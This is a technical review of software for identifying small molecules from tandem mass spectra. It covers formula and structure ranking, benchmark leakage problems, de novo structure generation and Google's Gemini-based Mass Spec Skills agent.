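SIRIUS applies this test to every peak at once by building a fragmentation tree. It takes one candidate formula as the root and lists the formulas that fit each fragment peak. It draws a possible link wherever one formula is contained in another, then looks for the best-scoring tree in which each peak has at most one formula and each fragment has one parent. For caffeine the result would look like this:

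```
C8H11N4O2+  195.0877
  └─ loses C2H3NO → C6H8N3O+  138.0662
       └─ loses CO → C5H8N3+  110.0713
            └─ loses HCN → C4H7N2+  83.0604
```

The fragment at 110.0713 could also attach directly to the root through a single loss of C3H3NO2, but two small, common losses normally score better than one large, unusual one. If the spectrum also had a weak peak at 97.0284, the formula C5H5O2+ would fit it, but caffeine would have to lose all four nitrogen atoms and keep both oxygens to produce that fragment. SIRIUS would probably treat the peak as noise and leave it out of the tree.

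The program builds a tree for each candidate formula and ranks the formulas by their best trees. *Fragmentation trees reloaded* (Böcker and Dührkop, 2016) presents the Bayesian scoring used in SIRIUS 3. One part of the score measures how plausible the formula and its losses are before considering the spectrum, using frequencies of common losses learned from data. The other part measures how well the tree fits the measured masses and intensities, so dismissing a strong peak as noise lowers the score more than dismissing a weak one. An odd formula such as CH10N10S is penalized but stays on the list, which matters because some real compounds have odd formulas, such as the pesticide methamidophos, C2H8NO2PS, which SIRIUS 3 identified correctly.

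Böcker and Dührkop tested the method on about 4,000 compounds. Using MS/MS spectra alone, SIRIUS 3 chose the right formula 76.0% of the time, compared with 14.6% for choosing the formula with the closest mass. They had no measured isotope patterns for these compounds, so they simulated the patterns and used them to discard most of the candidate formulas. That raised the accuracy to between 81% and 90%, depending on how many they discarded. The simulated patterns had no measurement error, but they were not included in the final score. Accuracy fell for heavier molecules, which have far more possible formulas.

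Data quality made a large difference. On spectra from MassBank, SIRIUS 3 found over 94% of formulas for two contributing laboratories and 54% for another. In an earlier contest, Dührkop and colleagues found that inaccurate fragment masses could worsen the ranking. For four compounds measured on a time-of-flight instrument, isotope patterns alone ranked the true formula first, but adding fragmentation trees moved it to second.

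In the same contest, misidentifying an adduct led to a wrong formula. Dührkop and colleagues mistook a peak at m/z 363.1079 for a protonated molecule and predicted C18H18O8. The peak was the sodium adduct of C17H16N4O4, whose protonated ion was at m/z 341.1260.

A newer program, MIST-CF, replaces the hand-built scoring with a neural network that learns from spectra of known compounds. Che, Du and Xu (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Formula and Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, compared it with SIRIUS using MS/MS spectra alone. The figures are the share of spectra with the true formula among the first five suggestions, after Che and colleagues had retrained MIST-CF on the same collection:

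| Adduct and collection | SIRIUS | MIST-CF, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Protonated, NIST 23 | 94% | 99% |
| Protonated, MoNA | 73% | 87% |
| Potassium, MoNA | 16% | 99% |
| Protonated after losing water, NIST 23 | 95% | 16% |

Each figure comes from 100 spectra or fewer, and the random split put similar molecules in both the training and test data. Even so, the reversals are too large to be due to chance. The retrained network is the better choice for a laboratory with many potassium adducts, and SIRIUS for one with many ions that have lost water.

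### MetFrag: breaking bonds

A correct formula can still match thousands of structures. MetFrag ranks them by in-silico fragmentation, computing the pieces each structure could break into. According to *Tackling CASMI 2012*, the structures can come from a compound database or from a program that generates them. MetFrag cuts each candidate's bonds one after another, opens rings by cutting two bonds, and checks whether any piece has the mass of a measured peak, allowing for a few hydrogen atoms that may have moved.

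Since 2016 its score for a candidate has been

score = Σ (m^1.84 × I^0.59 ÷ E^0.47)

The sum covers the peaks that the candidate explains. For each peak, m is its m/z, I is its intensity and E is the total energy of the bonds that must break to produce the piece. A peak's contribution rises with its m/z and intensity and falls as the bond energy increases. If the peaks at m/z 138 and 110 have intensities of 100 and 25, the peak at 138 contributes about 3.4 times as much for the same bond energy. MetFrag then divides all the scores by the highest, so the best candidate gets 1.

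An unknown with the formula C7H8N4O2 and a single strong fragment at m/z 138.0662 could be theobromine or theophylline. Theobromine can produce the fragment by losing HNCO, which cuts two carbon–nitrogen bonds. Theophylline can't produce it this way, because both of the nitrogens that could leave carry a methyl group. A program that only breaks bonds can still get a fragment of the right mass from theophylline by removing carbon monoxide from one ring and an NH group from the other, which cuts four carbon–nitrogen bonds. If all the bonds are equally strong, E is twice as large for theophylline and its score is lower by a factor of 2^0.47, so theobromine scores 1 and theophylline scores 0.72.

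The ranking is right, but a chemist would give the four-bond route much less credit. MetFrag has no model of which reactions happen in the collision chamber, so a large molecule with many bonds can match many peaks by chance. But it needs little training data, and the user can inspect the fragment proposed for each peak.

### CSI:FingerID: predicting substructures

CSI:FingerID, which runs inside SIRIUS, predicts the unknown's molecular fingerprint from its measured spectrum and fragmentation tree, without fragmenting the candidates. For each of several thousand substructures, a classifier trained on known compounds estimates the probability that the molecule contains it. SIRIUS then compares these probabilities with the candidates' fingerprints, which it computes exactly from their structures.

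Suppose the spectrum at m/z 181.0720 gives a probability of 0.1 for a methyl group on N1, the nitrogen that breaks away, and 0.7 for one on N7, a nitrogen in the smaller ring. Treating the two predictions as independent, the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Methyl on N1 | Methyl on N7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theobromine | No: 0.9 | Yes: 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Paraxanthine | Yes: 0.1 | Yes: 0.7 | 0.07 |
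| Theophylline | Yes: 0.1 | No: 0.3 | 0.03 |

The real score uses far more substructures and weights each by how reliably the classifiers predict it. This works even if nobody has measured theobromine, as long as the training data contain enough other molecules with and without each substructure. However, two candidates with identical fingerprints will always tie. A more accurate predicted fingerprint also doesn't guarantee a better ranking, because the remaining errors may be in the substructures that distinguish close isomers.

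The method also needs a spectrum with enough peaks. Böcker Lab's *Spectral quality*, a guide for SIRIUS users, estimates that three peaks measured to 1 ppm carry about 60 bits of information, whereas ten peaks measured to 20 ppm carry about 156. The usable amount is smaller in both cases because peaks from one molecule are related, which the estimates don't account for. The guide advises against removing noise beforehand, since SIRIUS considers up to 60 peaks and selects which to discard. This is the opposite of the advice for library matching, where dropping peaks below 1% improved the results.

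SIRIUS is free for academic users, and the company Bright Giant licenses it to everyone else, according to the Böcker Lab. Bright Giant's *sirius update* announced the end of support for SIRIUS 5 on 28 February 2026 and recommends version 6. The additions in versions 6.2 and 6.3 include a check against spectra of related compounds, which highlights the fragments and losses that a candidate should share with them.

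### CFM-ID, ICEBERG and GLACIER: simulating whole spectra

CFM-ID, ICEBERG and GLACIER predict a spectrum for each candidate structure, so that a database such as PubChem can be searched like a spectral library. A similarity score, such as cosine or entropy, then shows how closely the predicted spectrum matches the measured one. Unlike MetFrag, these programs also predict peak intensities, so a candidate scores lower if its predicted spectrum has a strong peak that the measured one lacks.

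CFM-ID breaks bonds as MetFrag does, but it learns from measured spectra how likely each break is. It treats the possible breaks as competing with each other and uses the resulting probabilities to predict peak heights. *Generating Molecular Fragmentation Graphs with Autoregressive Neural Networks* (Goldman, Li and Coley, 2023) describes ICEBERG, which uses one neural network to propose fragments step by step and another to predict the intensity of each.

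In *GLACIER*, Wang, Wang and Coley (2026) merge the two steps with a network that predicts a molecule's fragments together with their contributions to the spectrum. They borrowed the idea from computer vision, where older programs proposed regions of an image and then classified them, and newer ones do both at once. The network treats fragments as objects to detect in the molecule. It runs nearly eight times as fast as their previous two-stage model, which is important because the program must simulate a spectrum for every candidate.

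In a test on spectra from NIST20, GLACIER ranked the correct structure first 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the previous best method. Much of that gain came from an extra round of contrastive training, which teaches a model to separate the true structure from other candidates. Without it, the figure was 38.5%. On the public benchmark MassSpecGym, the extra training raised the figure only from 69.7% to 70.0%.

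Users of simulators need to know the collision energy at which the laboratory recorded the spectrum, because fragmentation changes with that energy. Public data often omit this value.

### COSMIC: is the top hit right?

All these programs rank a structure first, even when the true one is missing from the database. Their scores don't show which top hits to trust. A score depends on the number of peaks and candidates as well as on the quality of the match, so the same score may be excellent for one spectrum and poor for another.

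COSMIC is an addition to CSI:FingerID that estimates whether the top hit is correct. It uses several clues, such as how far the best candidate is ahead of the runner-up and how much of the spectrum the fragmentation tree explains. A classifier trained on hits known to be right or wrong combines these into one confidence score that can be compared between spectra. Suppose a search returns 1,000 top hits, of which 400 are correct. Reporting them all would give an error rate of 60%. If 90 of the 100 most confident hits are correct, a laboratory that reports only those 100 has an error rate of 10%, but it leaves out 310 correct hits.

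*High-confidence structural annotation of metabolites absent from spectral libraries* introduced COSMIC in 2021 and reports that it outperformed library search at producing confident annotations. COSMIC's developers ran it on 20,080 public datasets and annotated thousands of features with structures that had no reference spectrum. COSMIC doesn't change the ranking, so it can't move a correct structure from second place to first.

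### Contests and benchmarks

Researchers have tested this software in blind contests called CASMI, the Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification. The organisers measure compounds, publish the spectra and keep the answers secret until the teams have submitted. *Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification 2016* reports on 208 such challenges in two categories. The best methods ranked the correct structure first in over 30% of cases when teams could use only the spectra, and in 70% when they could also use any other information about the candidates. It also reports 41% and 76% "challenge wins" for the winning teams, but those figures measure how often a team did at least as well as its rivals, not how often it was correct.

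Developers have kept using the 2016 spectra. Hoffmann, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *MAD HATTER Correctly Annotates 98% of Small Molecule Tandem Mass Spectra*, ran CSI:FingerID on the 127 spectra of positive ions. They gave it the correct formula and had it rank all the PubChem structures with that formula, about 1,900 per spectrum on average. It ranked the correct structure first in 49.6% of cases, using classifiers trained without that compound. Outside testers need to check that the compounds were excluded from training, because the contest spectra were later added to GNPS and MoNA, and many programs have been trained on those collections.

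MassSpecGym is a much larger benchmark, with about 231,000 spectra in a fixed split. The test set contains 17,556 spectra of roughly 3,000 molecules, none of which closely resembles a training molecule. In the retrieval task, a program ranks up to 256 PubChem structures per spectrum. These candidates all have the correct mass in one version of the task and the correct formula in the other. *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (2026) points out that such benchmarks normally assume the true structure is on the list, which may not hold for a real unknown.

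Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026), in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, found evaluation problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that had reported results on the MassSpecGym benchmark, including leaks of test data into training. Another problem was that the correct structures in the candidate lists came from spectral collections and the decoys from PubChem, which wrote their SMILES strings differently. A program using only the style of the strings, and no spectrum, picked the correct structure 99.7% of the time. After Liu and colleagues rewrote every string in the same style, its accuracy fell to 8.2%.

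They then reran many of the methods on the corrected benchmark. The most recent result is from *Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5* (Xue, Wu and Zhang, November 2026). Top-1 accuracy is the share of spectra for which the first-ranked structure is correct.

| Method | Test | Candidates per spectrum | Formula given? | Top-1 accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
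| CSI:FingerID | CASMI 2016, positive ions | About 1,900 isomers | Yes | 49.6% | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023 |
| MIST | MassSpecGym, corrected | Up to 256 isomers | Yes | 40.3% | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| GLACIER | MassSpecGym, corrected | Up to 256 isomers | Yes | 39.5% | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| ICEBERG | MassSpecGym, corrected | Up to 256 isomers | Yes | 36.2% | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
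| MIST, with formulas from MIST-CF | MassSpecGym, corrected | Up to 256 of similar mass | No | 32.1% | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Xue and colleagues' system | MassSpecGym, corrected | Up to 256 of similar mass | No | 31.1% | Xue and colleagues, 2026 |

MIST is a neural network that predicts fingerprints, as CSI:FingerID does. The version in the table was trained partly on spectra that GLACIER had simulated for 4 million molecules. When trained without them, it scored 9.6%, so simulators may prove as useful for producing training data as for ranking candidates.

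The three MassSpecGym results obtained with the formula given are roughly comparable with each other, as are the two obtained without it, but results shouldn't be compared between the two groups. When Liu and colleagues gave MIST the true formula but kept the lists of candidates with similar mass, it scored 52.8%, well above its 40.3% on lists of isomers. Most structures on a mass-based list have the wrong formula, so knowing the right one rules out all but a few. Even choosing at random among those few gave the right structure 13.0% of the time.

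The 49.6% for CSI:FingerID doesn't show that it beats MIST. CSI:FingerID had many more candidates to choose from, which makes the task harder, but its training data could include close relatives of the test compounds, which makes it easier. Liu and colleagues' corrected leaderboard has no entry for SIRIUS. One likely reason is that CSI:FingerID runs as a web service, so outsiders can't retrain it on the MassSpecGym training data alone. So there is no fair published comparison between the current SIRIUS and its newest rivals on this benchmark.

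GLACIER's scores of 70.0% and 39.5% are both reported as MassSpecGym results, and Coley worked on both papers. About half the spectra in the full test set have no recorded collision energy, so Liu and colleagues had to estimate it for both simulators, which probably explains part of the gap. The 39.5% figure is the better one to compare with other methods, since they were all tested on the same full set.

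Xue and colleagues also measured how much the spectra contributed to their result. Their system uses DreaMS to pick a shortlist of candidates, then checks which of them can break into pieces of the right masses, much as MetFrag does. Peaks that fewer candidates can explain count for more. This second stage raised the accuracy from 21.0% to 31.1%, so checking how bonds could break can still improve the results of a modern neural network.

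But when they replaced every spectrum with an average one, the system was still right 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for a baseline that used only the candidates. When they instead swapped in the spectrum of a different molecule with the same adduct and precursor mass, accuracy fell by only 9 points, to about 22%. The remaining accuracy comes partly from the exact precursor mass, which narrows the list even when the fragments are wrong. The rest seems to come from the candidates, because molecules that chemists have measured differ from most of those in PubChem.

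### Ranking by literature counts

That difference is easy to exploit. Liu and colleagues ranked the isomers on each MassSpecGym list in the order PubChem returns them by default, without using the spectrum, and the first structure was correct 50.0% of the time. That is a higher rate than any method they tested achieved on the corrected lists.

Many programs deliberately use such information, combining the score from the spectrum with the number of papers or patents that mention a candidate, or the number of databases that list it. This is reasonable because most of PubChem's structures have never been found in a biological sample, and a drug that thousands of people take is more likely to be in a urine sample than a molecule someone once made for a patent. In Bayesian terms, the literature count stands in for the prior probability, and the spectrum updates it.

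Citation counts can weigh too heavily in the ranking. Hoffmann and colleagues report that PubChem has 8,384 compounds with the formula C17H21NO4. Cocaine has 35,200 citations, scopolamine (a drug for motion sickness) has 8,900, and more than 8,100 of the compounds have none. Suppose a program sets the prior in proportion to citations, counting one for compounds without any. Scopolamine then ranks above cocaine if the spectrum is at least four times as likely given scopolamine as given cocaine. For an uncited isomer to outrank cocaine, that ratio would have to be more than 35,000. Few spectra can separate isomers by that much, so the program effectively excludes the uncited compounds.

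Hoffmann and colleagues call compounds like cocaine "blockbuster metabolites". To show how little a high score proves, they built a parody program, MAD HATTER, which combines CSI:FingerID with deliberately silly facts from PubChem, such as the melting point and the number of words in the description that start with "u". The program reached 97.6% on the CASMI 2016 spectra, partly because they had trained it on the test compounds. After they separated the training and test data properly and used a smaller network, it still reached 76.4%, which would have won the 2016 contest. CSI:FingerID alone reached 49.6%.

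The silly facts work because they indicate how well known a compound is. Chemists measure the melting points of compounds they care about, and well-known compounds have long descriptions. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave the properly trained program empty spectra, it was still right 71.0% of the time, so the real spectra added only about five percentage points.

Tests of this kind overstate how useful literature counts are for real samples. Reference libraries are filled with compounds that are easy to buy, and these tend to be well known. Compounds in a library also get annotated more often, and so appear in more papers. A soil bacteria sample will contain many compounds that nobody has written about, and a program that favours citations will replace them with better-known isomers. Any later analysis of which biological pathways are active would then partly reflect the literature instead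 of the sample.

In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, CSI:FingerID had correctly ranked methyl 2-pyrazinecarboxylate first, but the added information moved 4-nitroaniline, which has more citations, into its place. A user who saw only the combined score could not have noticed the change. If the program also shows the spectrum-only ranking, a chemist can see that the two disagree and judge which to believe. Information about the sample, such as the retention time or the organism it came from, is safer to add because it doesn't favour well-known compounds in every sample. Environmental chemists also use production volumes to guess which pollutants are likely. These are a reasonable guide to what a river may contain, but they have much the same weakness as citations, because they can lead chemists to miss a pollutant that industry makes in small amounts.

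## Proposing structures that no database holds

Ranking can't find a compound that is missing from the database. For that, a chemist needs software that can propose structures itself.

### Three meanings of "unknown"

A compound can be unknown because it has no published reference spectrum, because the database lacks it, or because no chemist has described it.

A missing spectrum is the easiest problem to work around, because ranking programs such as MetFrag need only the compound's structure. Other methods start from known metabolites. *Metabolite annotation from knowns to unknowns through knowledge-guided multi-layer metabolic networking* describes one that links unexplained signals to known metabolites through likely reactions and similar spectra. That method found five metabolites that common spectral libraries lack.

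Whether a compound is missing from the database depends on which database the laboratory searches. A search limited to human metabolites will miss a plant alkaloid that PubChem lists, and a larger database solves that problem. But PubChem itself may lack an alkaloid that appears only in an old journal article, and a larger database then helps only if it includes that structure. *Who Is Metabolizing What?* puts the total across all public databases at 168 billion molecules. Nearly all come from GDB-17, a computer-generated list of possible small molecules, most of which nobody has ever made. Searching that many molecules makes it much harder to rank the candidates.

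Compounds that nobody has described are sometimes called "unknown unknowns". *Advances in decomposing complex metabolite mixtures* gives the example of five sarpagine N-oxide alkaloids, a group of plant compounds. Chemists predicted them from known relatives, isolated them and confirmed the structures by nuclear magnetic resonance. More reference spectra would not have helped identify them. In 2016, *Current and Future Perspectives on the Structural Identification of Small Molecules* estimated that even thousands of new spectra would probably not raise the share of identified metabolites much above 20%, because most of the unidentified ones were undescribed or too hard to isolate or make.

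A spectrum doesn't show which of these situations applies, so it makes sense to propose new structures only after library and database searches have failed.

### How a program generates a structure

Most current programs for de novo generation, which means proposing a structure without taking it from a database, work in four steps:

1. **Encode the spectrum.** The program takes the molecular formula as given and assigns a formula to each fragment peak. A neural network, usually MIST, reads the labelled peaks.
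2. **Predict a fingerprint.** The network estimates the probability of each of 4,096 substructures, where a substructure is an atom together with its neighbours up to two bonds away.
3. **Generate structures.** A second network, the decoder, receives the likely substructures and the formula and writes out molecules, often as lines of text similar to SMILES.
4. **Filter and rank.** The program discards invalid molecules and those with the wrong formula. It ranks the rest by how well they match the predicted fingerprint, how often the decoder produced them, or both.

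Suppose the unknown is theobromine, C7H8N4O2, and the decoder generates 100 strings. Ten do not represent valid molecules, and 20 have the wrong formula. The remaining 70 include 40 for theobromine, 20 for paraxanthine and 10 for other isomers. A program that ranks by frequency puts theobromine first without being given a list that includes it.

The fingerprint between the encoder and the decoder makes training much easier. *DiffMS* points out that only tens of thousands of structures have spectra, but a computer can calculate the fingerprint of any structure. Developers can therefore train the decoder on an almost unlimited number of structures, and need spectra only to train the encoder.

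With this arrangement, the decoder is trained on exact fingerprints but in use receives predicted ones that contain mistakes. If the encoder misses a methyl group, the decoder may build a plausible molecule that is the wrong isomer.

### From MSNovelist to MS-GPT

MSNovelist (2022) established this approach by feeding CSI:FingerID's predicted fingerprints into a network that wrote SMILES one character at a time. On the MassSpecGym benchmark, a version using MIST as its encoder got none of the structures right. DiffMS (2025), which instead built the molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, got 2.3% right.

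Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to text in *FRIGID* but changed how the program writes it. FRIGID estimates the string's length from the formula, starts with a row of blanks and fills them in one at a time, each time choosing the one it is most confident about. They trained it on up to a billion structures. It takes 6.6 seconds per spectrum, compared with 131 for DiffMS.

FRIGID can also correct its drafts. ICEBERG, the simulator described earlier, predicts a spectrum for each promising candidate. Suppose it predicts a fragment at m/z 124.0505, but the measured spectrum has no peak there. FRIGID lowers the scores of the atoms in that fragment and raises the scores of atoms in fragments that match real peaks. It then blanks out some of the low-scoring parts and fills them in again. Several rounds raise the time to about 86 seconds per spectrum.

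*MS-GPT* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focused on errors in the predicted fingerprint. Earlier programs usually picked one cut-off and treated every substructure above it as present. If the encoder gives theobromine's two methyl groups probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, a cut-off of 0.5 misses the second. MS-GPT tries 20 cut-offs, generates five molecules at each, and pools the 100 results. On NPLIB1, an easier benchmark of natural products, this raised Top-1 accuracy from 13.7% with the best single cut-off to 15.9%. Further training on predicted fingerprints, with their typical errors, raised accuracy to 17.1%.

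MS-GPT's first published score on MassSpecGym was 23.9%, the best figure as of August 2026. In October, Acikalin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported 30.2% in *GEMS*. Their program edits existing molecules instead of generating new ones. After the true structure is removed from PubChem, the program takes up to five PubChem isomers that fit the predicted fingerprint and changes their bonds up to three times. Each edit breaks two bonds and reconnects the loose ends differently, so the formula stays the same. For example, one edit turns theobromine into paraxanthine by swapping a methyl group and a hydrogen between two nitrogens.

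For about 73% of the NPLIB1 spectra, at least one of the starting isomers was a close relative of the correct structure, within three edits of it. GEMS took 3.3 minutes to process the 803 test spectra, compared with 26 hours for FRIGID. But GEMS needs isomers to start from, so it suits compounds that differ slightly from known ones better than compounds with an entirely new skeleton.

### When the training data contain the test molecules' relatives

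Neither the 23.9% nor the 30.2% reliably measures performance on unfamiliar molecules. *MassSpecGym* (2024) separates its training and test molecules by at least ten bond edits, so a program can't succeed by recalling a near-identical compound from the benchmark's own training data. But developers also train on millions of outside structures, and many have removed only exact copies of the test molecules, so near-identical compounds may remain.

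Liu and colleagues show how this can produce a correct answer from poor evidence. In one test, the predicted fingerprint had a similarity of only 0.61 to the true one, but the decoder still reproduced the molecule exactly. Its training data contained a structure with a similarity of 0.98 to the correct molecule, and the fingerprints of those two molecules differed at only one position. The encoder happened to predict that position correctly, so the decoder only had to make a small change to a molecule from its training data.

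To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained the same decoder on different sets of structures and tested each version on MassSpecGym:

| Test structures and relatives in the decoder's training data | Top-1, 2.5 million structures | Top-1, 50 million structures |
|---|---|---|
| All test structures added | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Exact test structures excluded | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Relatives with similarity of 0.7 or more also excluded | 6.4% | 9.0% |
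| Relatives with similarity of 0.6 or more also excluded | 6.0% | 8.9% |

Removing relatives of the test molecules from the smaller set lowered accuracy far more than adding the test structures raised it. The smaller set came from specialised databases, which contain more of these relatives. With 50 million structures, the rule made little difference, so decoder training alone can't explain scores above 20%.

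The encoder is a more serious source of inflation. Its developers trained FRIGID's original encoder on simulated spectra of PubChem molecules chosen for their similarity to the test molecules. Asher and colleagues compared 100 benchmark molecules with the 457,818 structures in that training set. The median similarity to the nearest structure was 0.82 even for the molecules they had classed as unlike the training data, and 0.90 for the others.

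Several of FRIGID's developers, including Liu, also worked on the audit. FRIGID's score fell by half when it used an encoder trained on molecules chosen without reference to the test set. Zhao and colleagues now use the same encoder for MS-GPT, and their current results are less than half the original figure.

| Method | Top-1 on MassSpecGym as first published | With the clean encoder |
|---|---|---|
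| MIST + MolForge | 31% | 3.3% |
| FRIGID | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| MS-GPT | 23.9% | 10.2% |
| GEMS | 30.2% | None published |

The largest drop in the table has a different cause. *One Small Step with Fingerprints, One Giant Leap* reported the 31% for MIST combined with a decoder called MolForge. When Liu and colleagues ran the encoder on 24 spectra at a time, its fingerprints had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones, compared with 0.46 when they ran it on one spectrum at a time. A programming error let the empty padding in each batch affect the predictions. The high score also seems to result from test data leaking into training, but the exact cause remains unclear because Liu and colleagues couldn't reproduce the encoder from its documented recipe.

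GEMS uses the encoder released with FRIGID, so it probably has the same problem as the original FRIGID. When Acikalin and colleagues retrained MS-GPT for comparison, they got 23.2%, much closer to the inflated figure than to 10.2%. If the GEMS score fell by the same proportion as the FRIGID and MS-GPT scores, it would be about 13–15%. That would still be the best result, but the estimate is a rough guess until someone reruns GEMS with the clean encoder.

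More accurate fingerprint predictions would help GEMS more than better searching. When Acikalin and colleagues ranked the same generated candidates with the true fingerprint instead of the predicted one, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 45.1%. In many cases, GEMS had generated the right molecule but ranked another above it.

Version 1.5 of MassSpecGym keeps the original division into training and test molecules. It adds sets of 2.5 million and 50 million structures for training decoders, which exclude every structure with a similarity of 0.7 or more to a test molecule. Liu and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy separately for test molecules with close relatives in the training data and for those without.

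A strict test can be harder than a laboratory's usual work. *MSAlign* (2026) finds that the test molecules in MassSpecGym form a cluster far from the training data, whereas many real unknowns are variants of familiar compounds. MS-GPT with a clean encoder scores 17.1% on NPLIB1, which requires only that training and test structures differ. A laboratory studying relatives of well-known natural products might get a score closer to 17.1% than to 10.2%.

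In another respect both benchmarks are too easy, because they supply the correct formula. On MassSpecGym, the formula predictor MIST-CF ranks the right formula first for only 50.5% of spectra, and a program that uses the wrong formula can't generate the right structure. The scores also ignore stereochemistry. When Liu and colleagues required the handedness to be right as well, FRIGID's score fell from 9.1% to 5.0%.

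Generation is therefore a poor substitute for a database search when the compound is in the database. Given the formula, MIST picked the right structure from a MassSpecGym candidate list 40.3% of the time, about four times MS-GPT's rate. Considering more of MS-GPT's suggestions helps little, since its first ten include the right structure only 13.2% of the time. The output is best treated as ideas for a chemist to test, and most of it would be Level 3 at best on Schymanski's scale.

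### Predicting metabolites before looking for them

Living things make most of their molecules by modifying others with a limited range of enzymes. Another approach is therefore to list compounds that probably exist, predict their mass spectra, and search the data for matches.

Enzymes often add an oxygen atom to molecules like theobromine. With theobromine itself, this would give C7H8N4O3 and a protonated ion at m/z 197.0669. If a signal appears there, software can compare its fragments with those predicted for each place the oxygen could go. Predicting an added oxygen would be right here, since the body turns some theobromine into 3,7-dimethyluric acid, which has that formula.

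Researchers found the sarpagine alkaloids this way. They applied reactions that occur in the family, such as adding a methyl group or an oxygen atom, to its known members to list possible relatives. *Biological Filtering and Substrate Promiscuity Prediction for Annotating Untargeted Metabolomics* uses a similar idea for whole organisms. It adds the possible side products of enzymes that act on more than one compound, which a standard list of an organism's metabolites leaves out.

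Rules of this kind cover only reactions that someone has written down. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language model-guided anticipation and discovery of mammalian metabolites*, instead used DeepMet, a language model that learns from the structures of known metabolites, written as SMILES, and generates new ones that follow similar patterns. According to *Exploring the “Dark Matter” of Human Chemistry*, an account from Amii, a Canadian AI institute involved in the work, candidate structures need to be filtered like this because there are about 10^80 possible small molecules and only a tiny fraction occur in mammals.

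DeepMet suggests structures without needing a spectrum. According to Paper Talk's *480-DeepMet*, a podcast summary, the researchers prioritized the structures that the model generated most often, reasoning that these best fit the patterns of known metabolism. Simulators can then predict a spectrum for each suggestion. The researchers compared the suggestions with data from biological samples and tested promising matches against synthetic standards.

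Researchers using DeepMet confirmed several dozen previously unrecognised metabolites in mouse tissues and human body fluids. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the compounds were real unknowns and the researchers compared them with pure samples. But the count leaves out predictions that failed or that nobody tested, so it can't give an accuracy rate or show whether DeepMet would beat MS-GPT or GEMS on a given spectrum.

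The two approaches also suit different samples. Predicting metabolites first works best where chemists already know much of the metabolism, as in mammals, because the model has good examples to learn from. Melnik, Semenov and colleagues proposed a related restriction in *DEEPNET-LLM* (November 2026), searching only among structures close to known metabolites. An industrial pollutant in a river may not resemble any metabolite, so a list built from metabolism is likely to miss it. A generator trained on a wide range of structures could at least propose it.

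## What Mass Spec Skills does and what its 97% result measures

Mass Spec Skills automates the older way of identifying a structure, which is to search a spectral library, then determine the formula, then rank candidates from a database. News accounts of the release don't mention any program that generates new structures. IT之家 reports that Google worked with analytical chemists and built on the field's open-source tools. Google added a Gemini model that chooses and runs the tools, along with written instructions for doing so.

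### Skills and the Antigravity platform

A skill is a folder containing what an agent needs for one kind of task. According to Google DeepMind's instructions for its public science skills, the folder holds a main file called SKILL.md (a short header and detailed guidance), a set of scripts, and sometimes reference documents. When a request fits the skill, the agent reads the guidance and runs the scripts. This lets ordinary programs do the arithmetic instead of the model, without retraining the model. Accurate arithmetic is important because an error of 0.002 in a mass can make a wrong formula appear to match.

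Anthropic, not Google, developed the skills format while building its coding agent, Claude Code, and added skills to Claude in October 2025. *Anthropic, Agent Skills 표준을 AAIF에 기증* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that more than 70 platforms support the format and that Anthropic gave the standard to a foundation under the Linux Foundation on 22 October 2026. In principle, a mass spectrometry skill could therefore run outside Antigravity, but the published results cover only Gemini models.

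Google had released several science skills before Mass Spec Skills. *Gemini for Science* (Kohli and Matias, 2026) introduced the first bundle in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that it drew on more than 30 life-science databases and tools, many of them for proteins and genes. On 3 November, *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented chemistry skills for drug discovery. Six days after Mass Spec Skills came out, *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) added two skills for scientific literature, one that assembles datasets and one that checks citations.

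The drug discovery release shows most clearly how Google divides the work. According to Park (2026), in *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시*, the language model plans the steps, searches databases and reasons about the chemistry, and fixed programs such as RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, do all the calculations on molecules. The skills also include expert advice, such as testing a prediction model on compounds newer than those it was trained on.

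Google demonstrated this with crizotinib and lorlatinib, two lung cancer drugs. In about an hour, the agent collected related compounds from papers and patents, trained models to predict their potency, and designed new ring-shaped variants. Google says one such round usually takes days. But the potency models performed poorly. On the 15 to 17 compounds held back for testing, their R² values were 0.38, 0.26, 0.20 and −0.16, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Correct RDKit calculations don't guarantee accurate predictions, and Google calls the designs hypotheses to test by experiment.

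### One spectrum from prompt to report

With Mass Spec Skills, a chemist describes the task and the instrument's tolerance in ordinary language and doesn't have to set up the underlying tools, IT之家 reports. Suppose a laboratory has an ion at m/z 181.0720 with strong fragments at 138.0662 and 110.0713 and a scatter of weak peaks. The chemist asks Antigravity to identify the compound, assuming a protonated molecule and an error of 5 ppm. The work then goes roughly as follows:

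| Step | What happens in the example | Established programs that can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise removal | The weakest peaks go | Most library-search software; SIRIUS selects peaks itself |
| Library search | Suppose no library spectrum fits | GNPS, NIST's software, DreaMS |
| Formula | C7H8N4O2 explains the mass and both fragments | SIRIUS, MIST-CF |
| Database candidates | Theobromine, theophylline, paraxanthine and other isomers | A PubChem query |
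| Comparison with fragments | Theobromine explains the peak at 138.0662 best | MetFrag, CSI:FingerID, ICEBERG |
| Report | Ranked candidates with the evidence for each | None; the language model writes it |

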